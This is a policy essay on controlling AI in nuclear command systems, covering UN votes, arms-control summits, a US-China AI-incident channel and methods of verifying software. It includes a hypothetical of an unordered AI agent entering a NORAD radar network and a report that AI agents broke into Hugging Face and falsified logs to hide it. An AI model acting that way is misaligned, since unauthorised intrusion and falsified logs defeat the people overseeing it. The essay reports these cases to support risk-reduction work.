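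Research is another way to involve governments that vote against resolutions. In the summer of 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) set up a centre on AI, peace and security. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, said that all of the P5 had helped to fund the centre, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). Four of them had voted against resolution 80/23 a few months earlier. Funding a research centre commits a government to very little, which may be why they agreed. In October the centre was due to open a forum on military AI and begin work on voluntary guidelines for companies. Those guidelines could reach the developers of military software, whom the Assembly's resolution on NC3 does not address.

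In the First Committee debate that autumn, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control over military AI. The United States told the committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

The NPT review conference seems a natural place to discuss AI in nuclear command. The P5 and almost every non-nuclear state attend, and the treaty already commits them all to pursue disarmament. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The conference also works by consensus, so any party can block a sentence in the final document or the whole document.

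The 2026 conference ran from 27 April to 22 May. The draft outcome included language on AI in nuclear command, but this was later removed. The claim that only Russia had opposed it is unconfirmed but plausible. Russia is on record as disliking undefined terms about human control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had proposed their own human-control language at the previous conference in 2022, so they would have had little reason to oppose a passage that repeated it.

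But they might well have opposed a passage modelled on resolution 80/23, which all three had rejected less than six months earlier. Who objected therefore depends partly on which wording was in the draft. Consensus talks can also hide opposition, because a delegation that dislikes a sentence can keep quiet if it expects another to get it removed. So even if Russia was the only state to speak against the AI language, the others may not have wanted it.

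The parties failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row, after those of 2015 and 2022, so the AI passage would have been lost even if no one had removed it. Documents that states can issue without others' consent, such as working papers and national statements, remain after a conference fails. The three Western powers made their 2022 promise in a working paper, and it remained on record after that year's conference failed.

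On 27 October 2026 the First Committee adopted Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, which notes that the NPT conference did not reach consensus. According to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), the vote was 150 to 7 with 25 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

### The follow-up to resolution 80/23

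Resolution 80/23 had put AI in NC3 on the agenda of the same session. An agenda item lets states submit a draft resolution but does not require them to. It is unclear whether Mexico or another government submitted a second text on the subject in 2026, and no vote on one has come to light. UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026) reports that the plenary vote on Japan's text is expected in early December, and the Assembly normally votes on the committee's other proposals at about the same time.

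News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that Manish Tewari, speaking for India in the debate on 19 October, acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". He also said that India was prepared to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement, but he offered only a principle for AI in nuclear command.

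If there is a second vote, any change among the nine will be more informative than the total in favour. If France or Britain moved from opposition to abstention, for example, that would suggest the sponsors had found wording closer to what those governments already promise.

### Conventional weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties, does not cover nuclear weapons, but it is relevant because AI-guided conventional weapons could strike radars or launchers that have a nuclear role. Its parties can agree on binding rules, as they did in 1995 when they adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely.

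The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them for a legally binding instrument. The month before, 163 states had supported a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it.

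In Geneva that majority had much less effect, because the convention's parties decide by consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama tried to start negotiations on rules for machines that can kill without human control, but failed. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, according to América TeVé's *Naciones en la ONU sobre robots asesinos con IA acuerdan más diálogos*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the parties left open whether any future measures would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a two-year postponement.

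States that want a binding rule sooner could negotiate among themselves outside the convention, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get a stronger text, but without the states developing the most advanced weapons.

### The ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021, bans its parties from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. By October 2025, 95 states had signed it and 74 had become parties, according to the United Nations. The treaty has no specific rule on AI. Its parties' own forces do not need one, because they are barred from having nuclear weapons and so have no nuclear launch systems to automate.

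The treaty's rules on assistance might reach further. Parties may not help anyone do what the treaty forbids, and they must prevent people on their territory from giving such help. A government could read this as forbidding a local company to supply AI for another country's nuclear command system. Ireland, for instance, is a party and hosts the European headquarters of several large technology companies. Each party's legislature and courts would have to decide whether such a sale counts as assistance, and an American company could still serve the Pentagon from the United States. But this is one of the few ways a state without nuclear weapons could use binding law against a supplier.

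The parties scheduled their first review conference for late November 2026. At such a meeting, they could agree on how the assistance rule applies to software. They would not need consent from any nuclear-armed state, but their agreement would not bind those states.

### The military-AI summits

The REAIM summits avoid the need for consensus by letting each government choose whether to sign. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 governments endorsed the Blueprint for Action, which repeats the three Western powers' 2022 wording on human control. Pakistan and those three powers endorsed it, but China did not.

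Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration, including France and Britain but not the United States or China. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

A voluntary summit lets willing governments move ahead without the others, and it can introduce precise wording that those governments may later bring to the UN. But a government that signs one year can stay out the next, as the United States did, without breaking any obligation.

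### Whether norms matter without the nuclear-armed states

Japan politely stated the main objection to such efforts when it explained its vote against the resolution on the ban treaty. Its delegate said that changing reality requires engagement with the nuclear-weapon states. The argument seems even stronger for AI in nuclear command, because only nine governments can decide whether to use AI in such a system, and none of them voted for resolution 80/23. On this view, the votes of the 118 governments that supported it restrain nobody and didn't require them to give anything up, since they have no such system.

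Events since the vote give the objection some support. In May 2026, five months after the Assembly had demanded human control over entire command systems, the Trump administration published a promise looser than the American wording of 2022. No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban treaty, and 45 states voted against the Assembly's resolution on it in 2025. States can also leave a treaty they have joined when they feel threatened. Bjertén and Varella report that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have begun to withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, mainly because of Russia.

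The usual reply is that norms shape what governments declare, and that these declarations can later become treaties. The best historical example is the NPT. Ireland first proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and not all the major powers supported the early versions. The General Assembly adopted a version unanimously in 1961, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the NPT in 1968.

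Latin America provides another example. *Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) discusses disarmament in the age of AI and looks back to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, drafted in Mexico City. The 1967 treaty bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of its protocols commits nuclear-armed states that ratify it not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties. All of the P5 had ratified this protocol by 1979, legally accepting a rule written by states without nuclear weapons.

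However, in both cases the nuclear powers gave up little. The NPT mainly restricted other countries, and the Tlatelolco protocol protected a region that none of the P5 had much reason to attack with nuclear weapons. A rule on AI in NC3 would restrict the nuclear-armed states' own command systems.

Nuclear testing is a closer comparison, because the rule restricts the nuclear-armed states themselves. The test-ban treaty never entered into force, yet North Korea was the only state known to have exploded a nuclear device in the quarter-century after India and Pakistan tested in 1998. Bjertén and Varella credit the treaty with making tests taboo. But the P5 had helped to negotiate it, and those with long experience of testing could manage without further explosions. The taboo may also be weakening, since in the autumn of 2025 the American president ordered testing to resume. A taboo on changing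 the software in a government's warning centre would be much harder to enforce through shame, because nobody outside the government can detect such a change, whereas seismic stations around the world can detect a nuclear test.

The evidence on AI itself is mixed. In resolution 80/23, the Assembly quoted promises that the United States, Britain, France and China had already made, so in those cases national declarations shaped the UN norm rather than the reverse. But Pakistan promised "meaningful human control" in reply to an earlier UN resolution on military AI, and Russia set out its objections the same way. India and Russia made statements about human control in 2026, after the Assembly had urged states to do so. The timing is consistent with the resolution having influenced them, but they may have had other reasons.

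RSIS considers the resolution a key platform for continuing talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, stresses the limits set by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. Both assessments fit what has happened so far. Norms without the nuclear-armed states have had some effect, because UN requests have led some of these governments to state their positions in writing. But there is no public evidence that any of them has changed a command system as a result.

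The Assembly could make more of this modest influence by inviting every nuclear-armed state to answer specific questions, such as whether its officers can see sensor data that no AI has processed, and whether a launch order can go out if nobody acts. A majority could adopt such a request even if all nine nuclear-armed states opposed it. Some would refuse to answer and others would answer vaguely, but other governments could hold a state to any specific answer it gave.

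## Agreements among nuclear-armed states and how they could be checked

Two rival states can sometimes reach agreements that a conference of 193 states cannot, because each has something the other wants. In 1963, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline that gave each government a fast link to the other. Most UN members have no nuclear forces, so they have little to trade in a negotiation about nuclear command. Two or three governments can also talk in secret and leave aside the dispute over disarmament that comes up in UN texts. If one of them breaks the agreement, another can stop complying in response, a sanction that a General Assembly majority does not have.

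The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, but nuclear war is much more likely between some pairs than others. Agreements between the United States and Russia, the United States and China, and India and Pakistan would cover a large part of the danger, but they would not cover the other 33 pairs. For example, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not help if a Chinese AI agent got into an Indian network.

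States outside such an agreement would suffer from a nuclear war, yet they cannot amend the text or find out whether the parties are keeping to it. The powerful states may also combine nuclear restraint with terms that outsiders dislike. In Shenzhen in November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and, in the same declaration, told the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said of the summit, according to The Korea Times.

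States outside these agreements also benefit, since a hotline that prevents a nuclear war protects everyone. They would lose less if the parties published their agreements and let others join. The Hague Code of Conduct, under which Britain and France announce their missile and space launches in advance, is open to any state.

### Hotlines and notifications since 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev announced his final offer over Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963, their governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link. The link used teleprinters, not telephones, connected by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language, so nobody had to interpret speech under pressure, and operators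 tested the line every hour.

The memorandum required each government to keep its end of the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but not to send messages or to tell the truth in them. The link was still useful in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, when President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were on their way to help a damaged US ship, before Soviet commanders could mistake them for an attack.

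In the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, often called the Accidents Measures Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, though only "as it deems necessary". They also promised to notify each other at once of certain events that could create a risk of nuclear war, such as an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, the detection of unidentified objects by missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems or their communications. The wording on interference fits an AI agent inside a warning network well, although the negotiators presumably had radio jamming in mind. The agreement has no expiry date and does not provide for inspections. China is not a party to it and has no similar agreement with the United States.

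In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, permanently staffed offices that exchange routine notifications in a fixed format. The launch-notification agreement of May 1988 requires each side to notify the other through these centres at least 24 hours before it fires an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. Compliance is easy to check because early-warning satellites would detect an unannounced launch within a minute or so.

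The centres have also served purposes their founders did not plan. On 11 September 2001, American officials used theirs to assure the Kremlin that US forces had not gone on alert against Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. The paper also reports that Washington and Moscow still carry out a range of Cold War risk-reduction measures, although New START has expired and they are at odds over Ukraine.

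India and Pakistan have a patchwork of arrangements:

- A telephone line has connected the heads of military operations in the two armies since 1971.
- Under an agreement of 1988 neither country may attack the other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them.
- Since 2005 each has had to give at least three days' notice of ballistic-missile tests.
- A 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons.

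In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which landed in Pakistan. India acknowledged the accident two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not used the telephone line between their militaries. The two countries' 2005 agreement covers only ballistic missiles and their 2007 agreement only nuclear weapons, so neither clearly applied. An agreement on AI incidents could leave a similar gap if its drafters listed only the accidents they had already seen. The telephone line did help in May 2025, when the two military chiefs used it to arrange the ceasefire that ended several days of fighting.

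These arrangements create a communication channel or require notice of events that the other side can often detect for itself. None of them limits what a government may install in its own command system. A rule about software inside a warning centre would be much harder to agree on.

### How the 2024 statement came about

The American promise to keep a human in the loop on nuclear decisions began as a minor item. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he suggested in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decision-making, Pentagon officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do that. An official commission on AI had recommended limits earlier that year. McGuire thinks the promise got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because the Pentagon had more important things to argue about.

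US diplomats then spent about two years persuading China to say something similar, which led to Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's statement on human control of nuclear decisions in Lima on 16 November 2024. They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The subject was new for the two governments, whose first formal talks on AI, in Geneva that May, are not believed to have dealt with nuclear decisions.

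Pranay Vaddi, who worked on the statement at the White House, counts it as a success when the same sentence appears in both governments' accounts of a meeting, but he would not call it an agreement. The statement set up no further talks. The wider nuclear dialogue had already stopped because China had suspended the arms control consultations that began in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

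### The AI-incident channel of September 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again in September 2026, during trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. A few days later, Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about the risks and benefits of AI, named after the term Trump prefers, and a "communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House expected the next exchange by November.

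Neither the channel nor the dialogue is specifically nuclear. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, led the American preparations. In November he told a New York audience that the two sides also expected to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is".

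InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement left open when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to disclose. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects the usual trigger to be an AI agent entering computers in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

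A channel with Triolo's threshold might carry messages every week, while one with Chan's might go unused for years and then have to work immediately. The busier channel is probably better for nuclear purposes, because its staff would know one another and would have practised. But a warning about a radar network could get lost among reports about websites, so messages about NC3 would need a separate label and a direct route to the leaders.

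Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, Washington might not know that an agent had escaped and so could not warn Beijing. McGuire said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow for now.

### The Shenzhen summit

Before the three presidents met on 19 November, sources told the South China Morning Post that diplomats were focusing on subjects where agreement seemed possible, particularly the role of AI in nuclear command. Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах*, which relays the report, adds that working groups had discussed AI in critical weapons systems and a joint statement against nuclear war.

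Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. The fourth repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The text does not mention AI, human control or command systems.

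Xi also proposed mechanisms for crisis communication, but the declaration does not set any up, according to a Responsible Statecraft analysis that Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين... لكن هل يتحوّل إلى اتفاق؟* summarises. Vladimir Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The text does not mention AI. One of the three may have refused a pledge on it, they may have run out of time, or two of them may have preferred to deal with it separately.

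The second explanation fits what followed. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. The same day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

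If Bessent's account is accurate, this understanding is broader than the one reached in Lima, because it covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones. It might apply to a large AI-guided strike on radars that are also used to detect nuclear attacks. But in the same interview, Bessent described it once as covering "any military decisions" made by AI and once as covering only "major" actions. A single agent's probing of a command network might not count as major until it had done serious damage.

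The new understanding is also less firmly recorded than the Lima sentence, which appeared in both governments' accounts. It was in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice.

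It is unclear whether the exchange due by November under the Super Intelligence Dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the White House may regard the presidents' conversation as the exchange. No separate meeting of officials had been reported by early December. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the Group of 20 summit in Florida.

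The promised nuclear dialogue could still take up the subject. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting it with a three-way agreement on launch notification and a risk reduction centre in China. The United States and Russia already notify each other of launches, as do Russia and China, so only the American-Chinese link is missing. Beijing has rejected new notification agreements, but it did announce the test missiles it fired into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. A Chinese centre staffed around the clock could also carry messages about AI incidents, and would help more in such incidents than another statement about human control.

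### Consultations among the P5

After New START expired in February 2026, a senior US official called bringing arms control to the P5 the "next logical, natural step", according to SpaceWar. China had just rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia as neither fair nor realistic, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. The P5 do meet, however, as the Arms Control Association's journal reported in November 2026 in "Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization".

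Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* cites the association as reporting that these closed consultations cover strategic stability and the risks of AI. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and no joint P5 text on AI has emerged. The five states may only have compared their positions.

Even so, the meetings give American and Chinese officials a chance to talk. Their technical discussions on nuclear matters in 2026 took place mainly alongside P5 meetings, according to a CNN report relayed in Știrile ProTV's *SUA și China discută vizite reciproce la instalații nucleare*. The P5 format may suit China because Chinese officials can discuss risks without seeming to enter the arms-control talks that China has refused.

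In meetings with US officials, Chinese officials raised the idea of visits to each other's nuclear facilities. The two sides discussed visiting the US Department of Energy's national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and US officials were also open to discussing visits to test sites. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a former US arms-control official, called such visits an extremely valuable confidence-building measure. The talks were informal and preliminary, and Trump and Xi did not discuss the idea when they met in September.

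Even a good agreement among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states would leave out India and Pakistan, one of the most dangerous pairs of nuclear rivals. Britain and France might also hesitate to join because they fear American concessions to Russia over Ukraine.

### The Brookings and Fudan proposals

The most specific proposals for the United States and China on AI and nuclear command come from Sisson at Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang at Fudan University. They published the proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit.

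Sisson's main rule is that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would draw explicit red lines that never allow AI to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack a nuclear command system, and that also protect critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and health care. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents that a government could use to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

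Sisson's rule would still allow a president to order a cyberattack on NC3, which would be extremely dangerous. The rule probably stops short of a ban because neither government would give up an option it might want in a war, and because a ban on intrusion would be very hard to enforce between states that constantly spy on each other's networks.

The rule also depends on what counts as starting an attack. Suppose an officer orders an AI agent to look for weaknesses in a Chinese logistics network, and the agent finds its own way from there into a warning network. A human started the operation, but nobody chose that target. To cover this case, the rule would have to require a new human decision before an agent enters anything connected to NC3. The agent would need a reliable way to recognise such systems, which is difficult because states keep the layout of these networks secret. States could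 exchange lists of protected networks, much as India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear installations, but an attacker could use such a list to find targets.

The rule could even make an accidental intrusion look more deliberate. If both governments trusted that only a person could order an attack on NC3, the victim of an intrusion would have more reason to believe that a person had ordered it. Jiang's hotline is therefore an important complement to Sisson's rule, because it gives the other side a way to explain that its agent acted without orders.

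Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a hotline with China would work. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls over the existing military line in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided how to respond, which may take days or longer, according to The Straits Times.

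The two governments also organise their work on AI differently. The Chinese foreign ministry's arms-control department handles nuclear weapons, and its formal remit includes AI. In Washington, work on AI is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, though the dialogue that Sisson and Jiang took part in helps to inform official talks.

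### An AI agent in a warning network

A hypothetical example shows the value of a hotline. In it, the United States and China are in a naval standoff near Taiwan. A Chinese company's AI agent, which nobody has ordered to attack anything, gets into a network that carries radar data to NORAD. The times below are invented.

| Minute | Without a channel for AI incidents | With a working channel |
|---|---|---|
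| 0 | A radar feed stops for a few seconds. Security software finds an unfamiliar program in the network. | The same |
| 5 | Analysts identify an AI agent that is collecting passwords, and trace its traffic to a server in Shanghai. | The same |
| 8 | Engineers disconnect the feed to contain the agent. Officers now have only satellites for part of the sky. | The same |
| 10 | The STRATCOM commander tells the president that someone in China may be blinding the radars. | The commander tells the president. A duty officer sends Beijing the server's address and asks it to stop the agent. |
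| 14 | Advisers cannot tell an accident from the start of an attack. The president orders bombers to disperse. | A Chinese duty officer replies that Beijing has received the message and is investigating. |
| 25 | Bombers take off. | The company shuts down the server at Beijing's request. American analysts see the traffic stop. |
| 30 | Chinese sensors detect the bombers. Commanders who know nothing about the agent order mobile missiles out of their garrisons. | Engineers start to check the network so that they can reconnect the radar. |
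| 45 | US satellites detect the missiles on the move, which seems to confirm that the intrusion was the first step of an attack. | The president keeps the bombers on the ground. |

Neither column of the example ends in nuclear war. Without a channel, however, both sides have moved nuclear forces within 45 minutes, and each can cite a real event as evidence of the other's intentions. Trump could try to telephone Xi in the left-hand column too, but a channel saves time because the staff, message format and route to the leaders are ready in advance.

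The Chinese reply is weak evidence of innocence, since an attacker would send the same one. Shutting down the agent is stronger evidence. Suppose American advisers initially think there is a 20% chance that China ordered the intrusion. If a guilty government would send a reassuring reply 90% of the time and an innocent government 95% of the time, the reply lowers their estimate only to about 19%. Suppose also that an innocent government would stop the agent within 15 minutes 70% of the time, while a guilty one would give up its attack that quickly only 10% of the time. If the traffic stops within 15 minutes, the estimate falls to about 3%.

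The numbers are made up, but the difference affects how a channel should be designed. The channel should carry explanations, but also requests for actions whose results the victim can observe. The victim could also ask the other side to keep its missiles where satellites can see them while engineers repair the network.

Freeman's objection applies to minute 14. If the Chinese duty officer had to wait for the leadership, Washington would hear nothing, and in a crisis that silence could easily look like guilt. Both governments could authorise their duty officers in advance to acknowledge a message, say that an investigation has begun and ask a company to stop an agent, none of which commits a leader to an explanation.

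Beijing might also lack accurate information to share. According to VOA, the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 tried to conceal their actions by falsifying logs. A company whose agent did this might sincerely deny involvement. The best message at minute 14 might then be that nobody knows yet, and a channel should let its users say so without embarrassment.

If the server had been in Russia, the 1971 agreement would have obliged both governments to notify each other, because there were signs of interference with a warning system and a real risk of war. A similar clause between Washington and Beijing would be short and could use the 1971 wording.

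### Why software is hard to check

Satellites can photograph a missile silo for decades, but software could be running on a thousand machines tomorrow without changing anything a satellite can see. Even with full access, inspectors could not tell how a machine-learning model would behave in a crisis by reading the billions of numbers inside it, and its owners could replace it as soon as the inspectors left. An inspector who learned enough to judge the model might also learn how to deceive it.

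To help a rival detect whether a program has been replaced, a government could give it a cryptographic fingerprint of the program, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. On a later visit, inspectors could check that the fingerprint still matched without reading the program. But they could not learn from the fingerprint what the program does, or whether the command centre relies on a different program in another room.

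Nuclear-armed states have made unverifiable promises about computer data before. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, and in 1998 the United States and China did the same. Nobody could check what coordinates the missiles' computers held, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. The promises improved relations a little but did not change what each side had to prepare for. A promise that AI will not make launch decisions could easily be just as hard to verify and have the same limited effect.

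This matters more when states have a reason to cheat. A government that automates retaliation to deter an attack has a reason to tell its enemies, because a secret system cannot deter them. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept its Perimeter system secret, perhaps because it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders that they did not have to rush a decision to launch. Cheating seems more tempting with warning and planning software, which helps a state act faster whether or not its rivals know about it.

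### Five ways to build confidence

Several measures could give a rival some evidence without opening up the software. The table compares them.

| Measure | What it shows | What a cheat could hide | What it reveals to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What a government is willing to say | Nearly everything about its systems | Very little |
| Exchange of doctrine | Which tasks AI performs and what officers should do when it fails | Secret orders, or practice that differs from the manual | How the command system works, and perhaps when it would launch |
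| Demonstration | That people can carry out a procedure with the equipment on display | Other equipment, or changes after the visitors leave | The layout of a site, and how fast and how well its crew works |
| Physical separation of launch networks | That no link connects AI to the launch equipment at one site | A link at another site, or a person who passes on the software's orders unread | Wiring, locations and possible weak points |
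| Notification | That a government reports events it has promised to report | Events that nobody else can detect | That an accident happened, and sometimes how someone discovered it |

A defector could expose a specific declaration as false, such as a statement that no launch order can go out unless two officers act. Exchanges of doctrine allow closer checking because each side can question the other. American officers could ask their Chinese counterparts what a warning centre does when its software indicates an attack but a radar does not. A government that lied would have to train its crews in different procedures from those it described, and its rival might notice when watching exercises.

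Demonstrations have a good precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured one explosion at each, to show that their methods could check a limit on the size of tests. The United States ratified the treaty containing that limit two years later. In a demonstration for AI, a warning centre might work through a simulated attack with its AI switched off. This would be evidence that the crew could manage without the software, though not that they would do so in a war. If American and Chinese officials begin visiting each other's laboratories, they could try a demonstration there first, on a mock-up that contains no secrets.

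Physical separation looks like the most promising of the five for the launch decision, because checking it means examining cables rather than software. Pravda.Ru lists several such safeguards, including isolated launch systems, mechanical devices that need two keys, and "data diodes", which let data pass in only one direction. The direction is crucial, because a diode that lets data flow from an AI system into a command centre keeps the centre's secrets from leaking out but doesn't stop a false warning from coming in. On a launch network, a diode could let reports about the missiles' condition out and let nothing in. A person would then have to enter the launch order by a separate route.

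Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' shape. They could similarly examine the cables that enter a launch centre while screens hid the rest of the room. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year. If a state had hidden AI links at a tenth of its launch sites, inspectors who visited 18 sites at random would have about an 85% chance of visiting at least one with a link, though they would still have to recognise it.

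But a state could cheat with one link at the central command post, which sends the orders, rather than links at a tenth of its sites. No government is likely to let a rival's engineers into that post, and they could not inspect submarines at sea either. Confirming separation also would not show whether the officer who enters the order has thought about it or merely copied it from a screen.

Notification is the least intrusive measure after a declaration, but much of it would depend on honesty. Satellites can detect an unannounced missile launch, while an AI error inside a warning centre may leave no trace outside. Governments would have good reasons not to report such errors, because a report would embarrass them and might reveal a weakness to an attacker. An intrusion into the other side's network is easier to check, because the victim may discover it and will then know whether it was warned.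 A government that expects discovery therefore has a reason to report the intrusion first.

States can also test a notification channel without revealing anything about NC3. The analysis that Lebanon24 summarises recommends regular tests of any emergency link that comes out of the Shenzhen talks. If American officers sent a routine message every day and nobody in Beijing answered, they would find out before an emergency that the channel did not work.

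## What a nuclear-armed government can do alone

A government can make its own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) safer without a rival's consent. It avoids most of the problems foreign inspectors would face, because its engineers can read the code, test the AI models and trace the cables. It is harder to make the rules last once they become inconvenient. The main instruments, shown here with American examples, differ in who can undo them and what happens if someone ignores them.

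| Instrument | American example | Who can change it | How it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 | The president | Officials follow it as presidential policy, but no court enforces it |
| Statute | Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | Congress, normally with the president's signature | "Shall" and "may not" create duties, while "should" states an aim |
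| Military directive | Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | The Department of Defense | Staff must obey it, but the department can grant waivers |
| Budget | Limits on what an agency may spend money on | Congress | Officials who knowingly spend forbidden money commit a crime |
| Procurement rule | Terms that suppliers must accept | The department, within the law | A supplier that refuses can lose the contract |
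| Testing and certification | Safety reviews of nuclear weapon software | The department, unless a statute requires them | A system that fails stays out of service |
| Legislative oversight | Hearings and compulsory reports | Congress | Officials must answer, but an answer stops nothing by itself |

### American policy and section 1638

The American promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it is one sentence in a paragraph about unintended escalation. In October 2024 the Biden White House went further and prohibited national security agencies from using AI to remove the human from these decisions. Both documents were presidential policy, which the next president could replace without Congress's approval. The clearest public sign that the policy survived the change of president is the Trump administration's national report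 to the 2026 NPT conference. The report's wording is looser, and other governments can quote it but cannot enforce it.

Congress wrote its own version into law in December 2024, in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section's heading calls it a "sense of Congress", meaning an opinion. The first half supports using AI to protect communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and model how weapons work, and urges care that AI does not leave critical weapons open to compromise. The second half states a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the need for human action to carry out the president's decisions.

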